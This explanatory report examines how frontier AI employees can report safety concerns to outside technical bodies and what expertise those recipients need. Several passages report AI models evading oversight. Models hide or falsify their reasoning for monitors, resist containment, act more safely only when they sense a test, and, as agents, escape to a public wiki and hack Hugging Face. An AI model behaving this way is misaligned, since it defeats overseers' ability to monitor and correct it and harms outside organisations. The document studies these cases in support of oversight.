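# Reporting AI Safety Concerns to Outside Technical Bodies: Who Should Receive Them and What Expertise They Need

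## What is an outside channel for AI safety concerns?

An outside channel for AI safety concerns is a way for someone who builds AI systems to report a danger to a person or body other than their employer. Engineers and researchers at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, sometimes notice problems that their managers have not fixed and that outsiders cannot detect. They can report these problems internally, to anyone from their line manager up to the company's board, or externally, to a lawyer, a private testing organisation, a government institute or a public authority.

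In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff take concerns about risk, anonymously if they wished, to regulators, the company's board and an independent organisation with "relevant expertise". They did not name the organisation or say what expertise would count as relevant.

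### How a company builds and releases a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through a neural network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the network's internal connections to reduce its errors. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. One common method, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for outputs the developer wants and penalises it for others. Developers alternate between this kind of training and testing until the results meet their specification. Next, they turn the model into a usable system by adding parts such as filters against harmful requests and software that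 lets it browse the web or run code. They then deploy the system and, in the final stage, monitor and update it.

Deployment includes use inside a company, and companies usually use their newest models internally before releasing them to the public. For example, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a test just before release cannot catch a model that misbehaves during training or while the company's own staff are using it.

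The AI industry's safety work relies heavily on tests. Staff check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how well its safeguards withstand people trying to get round them. Testers try to bring out everything a model can do, which they call elicitation. If they don't try hard enough, a capable model gets a low score and looks safer than it is.

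Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risk as its models become more capable. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such frameworks. The companies had set conditions under which they would halt development or deployment, and they typically planned tests during training and before and after deployment.

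When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a safety report, often called a "system card", that describes the tests it ran and what it found. The company largely decides how much to include. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and officials have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test their most advanced models, particularly models used only internally. Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets, which is a legitimate purpose, but it also means that an employee may be the only person able to compare the published account with what happened.

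### The kinds of concern

A concern is a worker's reasoned belief that an AI system, or a company's handling of it, is dangerous, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It may be about a single number in a test report or how a whole company is run.

First, a test may understate what a model can do. A team might give a model one hour to break into a practice network and report that it failed, when it would have succeeded with ten. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the usual caps on computing power in tests of AI agents have a similar effect. Raising the caps changed the agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which is another reason to doubt a reassuring score. The engineer who ran the test knows how hard the team tried to get the model to succeed, which a reader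 can't tell from the score in the published report.

An error in training can be even harder to see from outside. For example, an engineer might discover that a bug in the scoring code had been rewarding a model for hiding its mistakes. The finished model could still pass its tests, and only someone with access to the training records could trace the fault.

Weak security is a more familiar problem. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, says that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used access meant for an outside contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. An engineer who had warned beforehand that contractors' access was too loose would have been raising a concern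 of this type.

Other concerns involve broken safety promises, such as when a company pledges to test every major update for weapons-related abilities but ships one untested because a competitor is about to launch. Concerns can also involve incidents that a company keeps to itself. For example, an AI agent might get out of its test environment and into another organisation's computers, and the developer might tell neither that organisation nor any authority. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body. Whether the developer had to give such notice depends on where it operates and what the incident was, but an engineer can have a safety concern about the incident either way.

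### Concerns, breaches of law and leaks

Whistleblowing is when an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. Retaliation is dismissal, or any other harm done to the worker because of the report. A dangerous act may be legal, and *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* objects to ordinary whistleblower protection mainly because such protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

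*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) gives a US example of how awkwardly safety concerns can fit existing law. In July 2024, OpenAI employees brought a complaint under securities law, alleging in part that the company had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. The argument treated a safety concern as a breach of law because it affected investors' interests. Wilson and colleagues observed that this argument would fail against a company that had built equally dangerous models but made no such commitments.

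California and New York have since passed statutes on frontier AI, and the European Union began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, so a larger share of safety concerns now also amount to possible violations. Safety concerns and legal violations still don't always overlap, because a cursory test may be legal where the engineer works and a clear breach of a paperwork requirement may endanger nobody.

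Where a protective law applies, Wilson and colleagues explain, a worker typically needs reasonable cause to believe the allegation, even if it turns out to be wrong. The kinds of allegations covered vary from place to place. Wilson and colleagues contrast California's general whistleblower law, which covers illegal acts, with New York's, which also covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety.

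Reporting a concern means giving a recipient only the information they need to judge the danger or act on it, whereas leaking means giving confidential material, without permission, to the press, a competitor or the public. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act makes roughly the same distinction. It allows workers to disclose a trade secret to a lawyer or government official, or in a court complaint under seal, when they are reporting a suspected violation of law, but it does not exempt disclosures to journalists. Wilson and colleagues add that workers can often report a concern without revealing a trade secret. A training technique may well be a trade secret, but the finding that a model poses a substantial risk may not be.

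The boundary between outside reporting and public disclosure is not always clear. Wilson and colleagues sort disclosures into three levels: to the employer, to a government body, and to the public. They count a disclosure to anyone outside the company and the relevant authorities as public. Under this scheme, an engineer who writes in confidence to a nonprofit testing organisation has made a public disclosure, even if the nonprofit never shares the information.

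Some people inside the companies also see going to the press as a reasonable option when they have no proper reporting channel. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee who said in an anonymous survey that telling journalists anonymously might be the most effective way to raise an urgent and significant concern, but who would have preferred a more direct and structured channel had one existed. The signatories of the 2024 letter similarly argued that staff should keep the freedom to go to the public until their company has a proper reporting process. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with the company's process once it exists.

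### What a recipient can do with a report

A recipient with more than a handful of reports first triages them by seriousness and credibility. It might then advise the worker, verify the concern, compel the company to act, or inform the public.

An engineer can seek advice before making a report. A lawyer can explain which documents to leave alone and which authorities the law recognises. A technical expert can say whether an odd test result is a sign of danger or has an ordinary explanation, and may need only a general description that reveals nothing confidential.

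Verification means finding out, from records or new tests, whether the concern is true. It takes access as well as skill. To check a claim that a test understated a model's abilities, someone has to rerun the model with more time and better tools, or at least read the logs of the original run. To check a claim of weak security, someone has to see who could log in to which systems.

Compelling a company means making it do something it would rather not do. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), officials in the European Union can do this by requesting information and documents, obtaining access to a model to evaluate it, requiring corrective measures, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

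Informing the public may mean publishing a full investigation report or a short warning. This can pressure a company that no authority can order to act. It can also reveal the worker's identity if only a few people could have known the published facts.

Few bodies can do all four. A lawyer cannot test a model. A private evaluator may be able to test one expertly and publish the result, but it depends on the company for access and cannot order it to do anything. A regulator has legal force but may lack the specialists to judge a technical claim, and it may have to keep what it learns confidential. Older industries also divide the work. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration investigates safety hazards that workers report and can impose sanctions, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration handles complaints of employer retaliation.

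### The main candidates

Confidential advisers include lawyers and small organisations that support whistleblowers, such as Psst.org and OAISIS/Third Opinion. Both organisations are among the groups behind the brief by Wilson and colleagues.

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models or review a developer's safety practices. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and its work includes evaluations and incident investigations. It is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it extensive free use of their models. According to *About Apollo*, Apollo Research looks mainly for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and in 2026 it announced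 a pilot that places six of its people inside OpenAI for four months. Evaluators who work inside a developer in this way, with access to its systems and staff, are called embedded evaluators. An auditor has the narrower task of checking a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard and giving a formal opinion.

National AI institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI but generally cannot punish anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, informs ministers and allied governments, and has more than 100 technical staff. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

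Its American counterpart has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that they have complied unevenly. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation still appears on much of NIST's published work. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI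 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

A regulator is a public authority that can demand information, give orders or seek penalties under a law. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It has more than 125 staff, and the Commission's *European AI Office* lists technology specialists, lawyers and economists among them. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. People working with AI providers can use its online tool to report possible violations in confidence, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

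In the United States, much of the comparable legal power lies with state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under the state's frontier AI law, and New York's legislature has given its attorney general a similar role.

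## Why take a concern to outside experts?

In June 2024, the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for staff to raise concerns with boards, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. A few weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad agreements not to criticise it, or else lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce those terms (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

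OpenAI replied that it welcomed "rigorous debate". It pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both belong to OpenAI, so neither met the request for an independent organisation.

The case for taking a concern to an outside technical body rests on several claims, each of which is true of some concerns and false of others. People inside a company see dangers before anyone else does, and much of what worries them breaks no law. The evidence is often ambiguous, and the company has a financial interest in how it is read. A recipient without technical training can't tell a serious concern from a mistaken one, so the worker needs someone who is both independent and expert.

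### Who sees a danger first

Bullock and Arnold argue that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. This is most plausible for unreleased models. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Nobody outside the companies could have watched those tests, and readers can't check the accounts because the sources are anonymous.

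Outsiders sometimes find a problem by themselves. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had been writing on a German wiki for software developers. They found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

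Insiders still knew about the incident first. OpenAI's leaders had learned of it weeks earlier, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The outside researchers found out because the agents had left traces on a public website. An error in the code that scores a model during training leaves no such traces, so an insider's report may be the only warning of it.

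### Dangers that break no law

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose routine safety test shows that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to bypass, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal and doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have any legal remedy.

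California has since passed its frontier AI law, and a company that misdescribed its tests there might now be violating it. But the wiki incident suggests that gaps remain. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such an incident. In Europe, OpenAI had signed a code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web observed that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into either category.

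OpenAI responded with a voluntary system. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. OpenAI also released six reports on incidents from the previous six months. Outsiders now learn more than they did before, but OpenAI still decides what to disclose. An employee who thought the company had left out a seventh incident might have no violation to report to a regulator, but an expert body could at least judge whether the incident mattered.

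### Ambiguous evidence and an interested company

Suppose a new model writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessor but answers hard questions better. It may have learned to conceal its reasoning from monitors, or it may simply need fewer written steps. An engineer may suspect concealment, while a manager with a deadline may prefer the explanation that wouldn't delay the launch. Finding out which is right takes experiments, such as altering the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

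Even insiders with full access can disagree. In Mills's report, some believed that researchers could solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. An outside expert might be just as unsure, but can add the judgement of someone who gains nothing from the launch.

The signatories of the 2024 letter said that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Researchers and employees similarly told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The companies dispute this. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. A company also has commercial reasons to catch a dangerous fault early. Its financial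 incentives therefore make its own assurance weak evidence, but they do not prove that it has reached the wrong answer.

Disputes about the people who raise concerns are just as hard to judge from outside. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her concerns had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue for stronger whistleblower law, but they concede that almost no one could prove the firing was retaliation.

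How much expertise a recipient needs depends on the claim. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a lawyer with both documents could see that the internal test results differ from the public statement, but it would take someone who knows how to attack a model to judge whether the safeguards are easy to get round. Similarly, a non-specialist can check whether a company ran a test it had promised, but would struggle to judge whether the test was any good.

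### What the companies' own channels offer

OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier AI company, and replaced it with a much longer version in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) distinguishes misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which include unsafe model behaviour, insufficient safeguards and gaps in the launch process. Staff can report both kinds of concern to the Compliance team or through an anonymous Integrity Line, which Compliance manages.

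OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. In a misconduct case, an investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. For a safety concern, Compliance consults "relevant subject matter experts" to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then take the issue to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

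An engineer who reported that a test had understated a model's abilities might be told that the proper committee had considered the test, even though no one had rerun it. If the engineer alleged an intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies, an investigator could look into it as misconduct.

OpenAI also tells staff that they may report to an outside authority without notifying the company. The authorities it lists are all public bodies, such as Congress, financial and employment regulators and California's attorney general. The list does not include an independent expert organisation of the kind the 2024 signatories wanted, and OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct.

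The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the nonprofit that runs the Third Opinion advice service, had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI its criticisms. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partially addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations and was the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. But AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance was of executives and lawyers, or whether the subject matter experts came from inside or outside the company. It also found no way to appeal an outcome, no assurance that the promise of no retaliation was legally enforceable, and no commitment to publish figures on how the system performs.

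In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI welcomed Anthropic's commitment to internal and external reviews of compliance with the policy, which no other frontier AI company had made publicly. Anthropic said that its other, unpublished policies dealt with other kinds of misconduct.

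In a separate account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for breaches of the framework. An engineer worried about a danger the framework doesn't mention could use the forum, but the anonymous channel is meant for breaches. As of December 2025, four of the six major companies AIWI tracked had published no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one.

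### What 30 whistleblowers did

Whistleblowing cases from other industries give some idea of what happens when internal channels fail. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. Beri and Baker filled in 58 fields for each case from interviews, news reports and academic work, typically in 90 to 180 minutes. They gave a range where the record was unclear, so "57–67%" means 57% of cases certainly fitted the description and up to 67% may have.

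Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. In at least 40% of cases, doubt that anyone would act on the report had discouraged the whistleblower from making it.

At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, but at least a third also seemed to bear a grudge. A grudge doesn't make a report false, but it is another reason to have a neutral person check it.

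The shift toward outside reporting is consistent with people going outside when internal reporting fails, but the sample can't show how often internal reporting works. If a manager fixes a problem quickly, the employee who raised it doesn't become a famous whistleblower. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only well-known cases in which the report eventually had an effect. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 cases were representative, a figure of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Beri and Baker studied how to attract reports, not how an office should process them, so they offer little evidence on whether expert recipients judge reports better than lay ones.

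Their figures also don't show that reporting outside is more dangerous than reporting inside. AIWI cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. But 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had also reported internally first, so most retaliation cases would begin with an internal report even if that route carried no extra risk.

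### The fraud figures

Advocates of whistleblowing often claim that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud, while internal audit uncovers 16.5%. The numbers appear to come from the 2016 *Report to the Nations*, a survey of fraud investigators by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. In that survey, about 39% of cases were discovered through tips and 16.5% through internal audit. Some of the tips came from customers and suppliers, so insiders accounted for less than 39%. The survey also covered only detected fraud.

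Fraud may be a poor guide to technical risk. A bookkeeper who notices payments to a supplier that doesn't exist has good reason to suspect theft, and an investigator can confirm it from bank records. An engineer who thinks a model could escape its test environment is predicting something that may never happen, and there may be no record that settles the matter. The comparison with internal audit is also imperfect, because auditors examine accounts periodically while AI companies test their models throughout development. The fraud figures support the claim that people close to an organisation notice things its formal checks miss, but they don't measure how often an AI engineer's alarm would prove correct.

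### The companies' objections

Companies' most obvious concern is protecting their secrets. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, executives fear giving staff "carte blanche" to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. The risks go beyond lost profits, since a detailed report about weak safeguards could show people how to defeat them, and a small nonprofit may be easier to hack than the company it is trying to help.

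The usual reply is to limit what the worker discloses and to whom. The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets, which a report of danger often need not reveal. Bullock and Arnold support a bill in Congress that would protect reports of danger made within the company or to appropriate government officials, but not those made to the media or watchdog groups. These limits answer the objection well for government recipients, but much less well for a private expert organisation. It would have to show that it could keep secrets, and the bill would still not protect the people who reported to it.

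False alarms are another drawback. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people sift such tips, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each. A tip that earns no award is not necessarily false, but a recipient may have to read many tips to find each useful one. If an engineer misreads a graph and reports a mistaken concern, an AI company might have to delay a launch or answer a damaging accusation.

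Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they get a company penalized for something it didn't do. Expertise helps here because a recipient who can spot a misread graph can drop the matter before it reaches the company or the public. A private adviser who only tells the engineer about the mistake does the company almost no harm.

Outside reporting might also make people less candid at work. Researchers who think a colleague may pass their doubts to outsiders could stop writing them down, and a safety team depends on people admitting that a test looks wrong. OpenAI tells its staff that it values and protects internal disagreement, and it has reason to want that disagreement to stay frank.

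Some evidence suggests that AI workers already hold back concerns inside their companies. In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky (Mousicos, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, 2026). When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity. The 82% figure should be read with caution because the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, and "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of frontier AI companies.

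A field study at a global consulting firm is more careful but less directly relevant. In *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, Tamme and colleagues (2026) compared employees' survey ratings with what they told an AI interviewer about the same themes in the same session. In 20–41% of 44 sessions, depending on the cutoff for a favourable rating, an employee gave a favourable rating and then voiced a substantive concern. Employees also softened their criticisms, to a degree that varied with how legitimate they thought the process was.

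Neither source shows whether an outside channel would make people more or less open. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that companies often improve their internal channels after countries pass whistleblower protections. Koch campaigns for such protections, but the effect he describes is plausible, since a company has more reason to listen to its staff if it knows they can take their concerns elsewhere.

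Finally, outsiders may lack context. OpenAI rightly describes evaluating and resolving safety concerns as "a high context endeavor". A test that looks weak may be one of several that together cover the danger, and a safeguard that fails may have a backup. The engineer who reports the problem may not know about the other tests or the backup, and an outside expert who hears only the engineer's account could confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

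OpenAI's Compliance team faces a milder version of this problem, so it consults specialists. An outside expert would likewise know which questions to ask, such as whether anyone had repeated the test with more computing power or what other safeguards were in place. The engineer may be unable to answer them. Unless the expert already had access to the company's records and staff, they would then have to ask the company, and asking could reveal that someone had reported a concern.

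## What must a recipient know and be able to do?

Suppose an engineer reports that a new model has started hiding its reasoning. The recipient has to understand the experiment behind the claim, ask for the right records, know which laws might apply and keep the engineer's name from the company. Few people can do all of this. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says an audit team needs experts to match every role on the development team. A single report usually concerns only one part of a company, whereas an audit may cover all of it. A recipient might therefore need only one or two specialists at a time, but can't know in advance which ones.

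### Reading a test result

Suppose a company responds to a concern by saying that its model failed all 20 attempts at a hacking task. An experienced tester would ask whether the model had tried and failed or had refused to try, while a recipient who didn't know to ask this might close the case. Safety training can make a model refuse a task it is able to do, and a careless test counts refusals as failures. The tester would want to repeat the task on a version of the model without that training.

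A recipient's ignorance can also cause false alarms. If a researcher tells a model to play a villain, the model may write that it wants to escape, and a recipient who hasn't read the instructions may take the transcript as evidence of danger.

Test results are harder to interpret when a model notices that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. When they removed passages where the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model's ordinary test score therefore made it look safer than it was.

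A recipient also can't rely on what a model writes to tell whether it suspects a test. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, while measurements of its internal activity found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal activity and raw reasoning, and to any method the company itself uses to suppress a model's suspicion of a test. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from wider access, but Anthropic's measurements support its point.

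Even the tester's identity can affect the result. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models behaved slightly differently depending on who they believed was talking to them. Their answers tended to be more cautious with staff of AI companies. The reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models.

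### Security and biology

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model. For example, a company may tell a recipient that it monitors its AI agents for misbehaviour. Checking whether the monitoring works takes some skill in computer security, and someone who has only studied models may not know how to attack it. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Later in the year, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that also found new weaknesses. A recipient without such skills would have had to take both companies' word that their monitoring was adequate.

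Reports about biology require a different specialist. An engineer might report that a model gives detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A computer scientist may mistake a fluent, confident answer for instructions for making a weapon, while a virologist might see that it repeats a textbook and leaves out the difficult step. Overlooking a dangerous answer is a worse mistake. A short, dull remark about how to fix a failed experiment could be the help that a would-be attacker lacked, and probably only someone with laboratory experience would notice. The recipient doesn't need to employ a virologist, but does need to recognise when to consult one.

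### Investigating and classifying a report

A recipient who can judge the science may still be a poor investigator. A good investigator asks the engineer what they saw themselves and what they heard from others, secures records before anyone can change them, and checks the company's explanation against a source the company doesn't control. Documents alone rarely suffice. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily."

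A recipient must be able to choose which records to read. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a scathing blog post on METR's methods, reports that the investigators spent their first two visits on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and received the full set on their third visit. A search of this kind can miss an agent that broke in without leaving the expected signs, so an investigator needs the full set, or at least a sample that the company didn't choose.

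The recipient also needs to know enough law to classify the engineer's report. A technical reader may notice that a test was poorly designed but miss what a lawyer would catch, that the company described the test falsely in public. The engineer may then never learn that a public authority could act on the report. But a recipient who treats every report as a legal question will drop those that reveal no violation, no matter how dangerous the model is.

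### The check that would settle each concern

The table matches common concerns with what a recipient would need to resolve them.

| Concern | Knowledge | Access | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test understated what a model can do | Elicitation | The model, its tools and the original test logs | Rerun the test with more time, better tools and a version that doesn't refuse |
| A model behaves well only when it notices a test | Experiments on a model's reasoning and internal activity | Raw reasoning, internal activity and the means to alter them | Suppress the model's suspicion of a test and see whether its behaviour changes |
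| A fault in training rewarded bad behaviour | Machine-learning engineering | Scoring code, training records and saved versions of the model | Rescore old outputs with corrected code, then compare versions from before and after the fault |
| Security is weak | Computer security | Account permissions, login records and permission to attack | Try to break in |
| A model could help someone make a biological weapon | Biology and laboratory practice | The model without its safeguards, in a secure setting | Have specialists grade its answers, or test whether it helps novices with a harmless substitute task |
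| The company broke a safety promise | Law and some knowledge of testing | The promise, test records and release dates | Compare what the company did with what it promised |
| The company concealed an incident | Computer forensics and reporting law | Logs of the agent's actions and the affected organisation's records | Match the two sets of records |

Some of these checks are much more conclusive than others. Release dates can prove that a company skipped a promised test. Observing a model after suppressing its suspicion that it is being tested gives weaker evidence, because a model that still behaves well may be safe or may still have noticed the test. Most of these checks require access that only the company can give.

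### What expertise adds to triage

Suppose a recipient gets 100 reports, of which 10 are serious. A lay reader who catches 60% of the serious ones and wrongly passes on 30% of the rest forwards 33 reports, of which 6 are serious. An expert who catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly passes on 10% of the rest forwards 18, of which 9 are serious.

The expert finds three more real dangers than the lay reader and creates about half as much work for investigators. They would open five or six of the lay reader's cases to find a serious one, but only two of the expert's. These rates are invented, and the expert's advantage depends on how much the two readers really differ.

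The result also depends on what share of reports are serious. If only 2 in 100 were, the expert would forward about 12, and 10 of them would be false alarms. Someone would still need to investigate the forwarded reports, even if the first reader were very good.

The expert will also catch fewer serious reports if the lay reader sorts them first. If the lay reader passes on only 33 of the 100 reports, including six serious ones, the expert will catch 90% of those six, or between five and six. The four serious reports that the lay reader screens out never reach anyone who could recognise them. A lay reader may not know which cases are difficult, so a recipient with a single expert may not be able to save that person for those cases.

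### How the SEC missed Madoff

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had never worked for Bernard Madoff, warned the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005 that Madoff's investment business looked like a fraud. In December 2008, Madoff confessed to running a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) explains how the agency missed it.

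Markopolos presented his first complaint in person at the SEC's Boston office. He and an SEC accountant both testified that the senior official there clearly did not understand it. The Inspector General concluded that the official's lack of understanding was probably why the Boston office neither pursued the complaint nor passed it to the office responsible for New York, according to a summary quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Madoff*.

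The 2005 version was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. For example, Madoff's returns were impossibly steady, and he claimed to trade an unrealistic volume of options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. A lawyer who had recently finished law school and had never led an investigation did most of the work on this complaint. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the Inspector General told the Senate that the staff failed to appreciate the analysis and doubted it almost immediately. They spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his disclosures to investors were adequate, rather than on the alleged fraud.

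Two days before SEC investigators were due to question Madoff under oath, their staff lawyer phoned an official at the NASD, the securities dealers' own regulator. The official later said that he had answered "extremely basic questions" about options and warned that the team needed to do more homework. The team went ahead anyway, and Madoff gave them his account number at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a clearing house whose records would have exposed him. He told the Inspector General that he thought "it was the end game, over", according to Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*, but the SEC never called DTC.

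The SEC lacked investigative discipline as well as expertise. Inexperience with options helps explain why the staff undervalued the complaint, but they also failed to call a clearing house to ask whether a trade had happened, which takes no financial training. They had even asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a certain date, learned that he held none, and done nothing about it.

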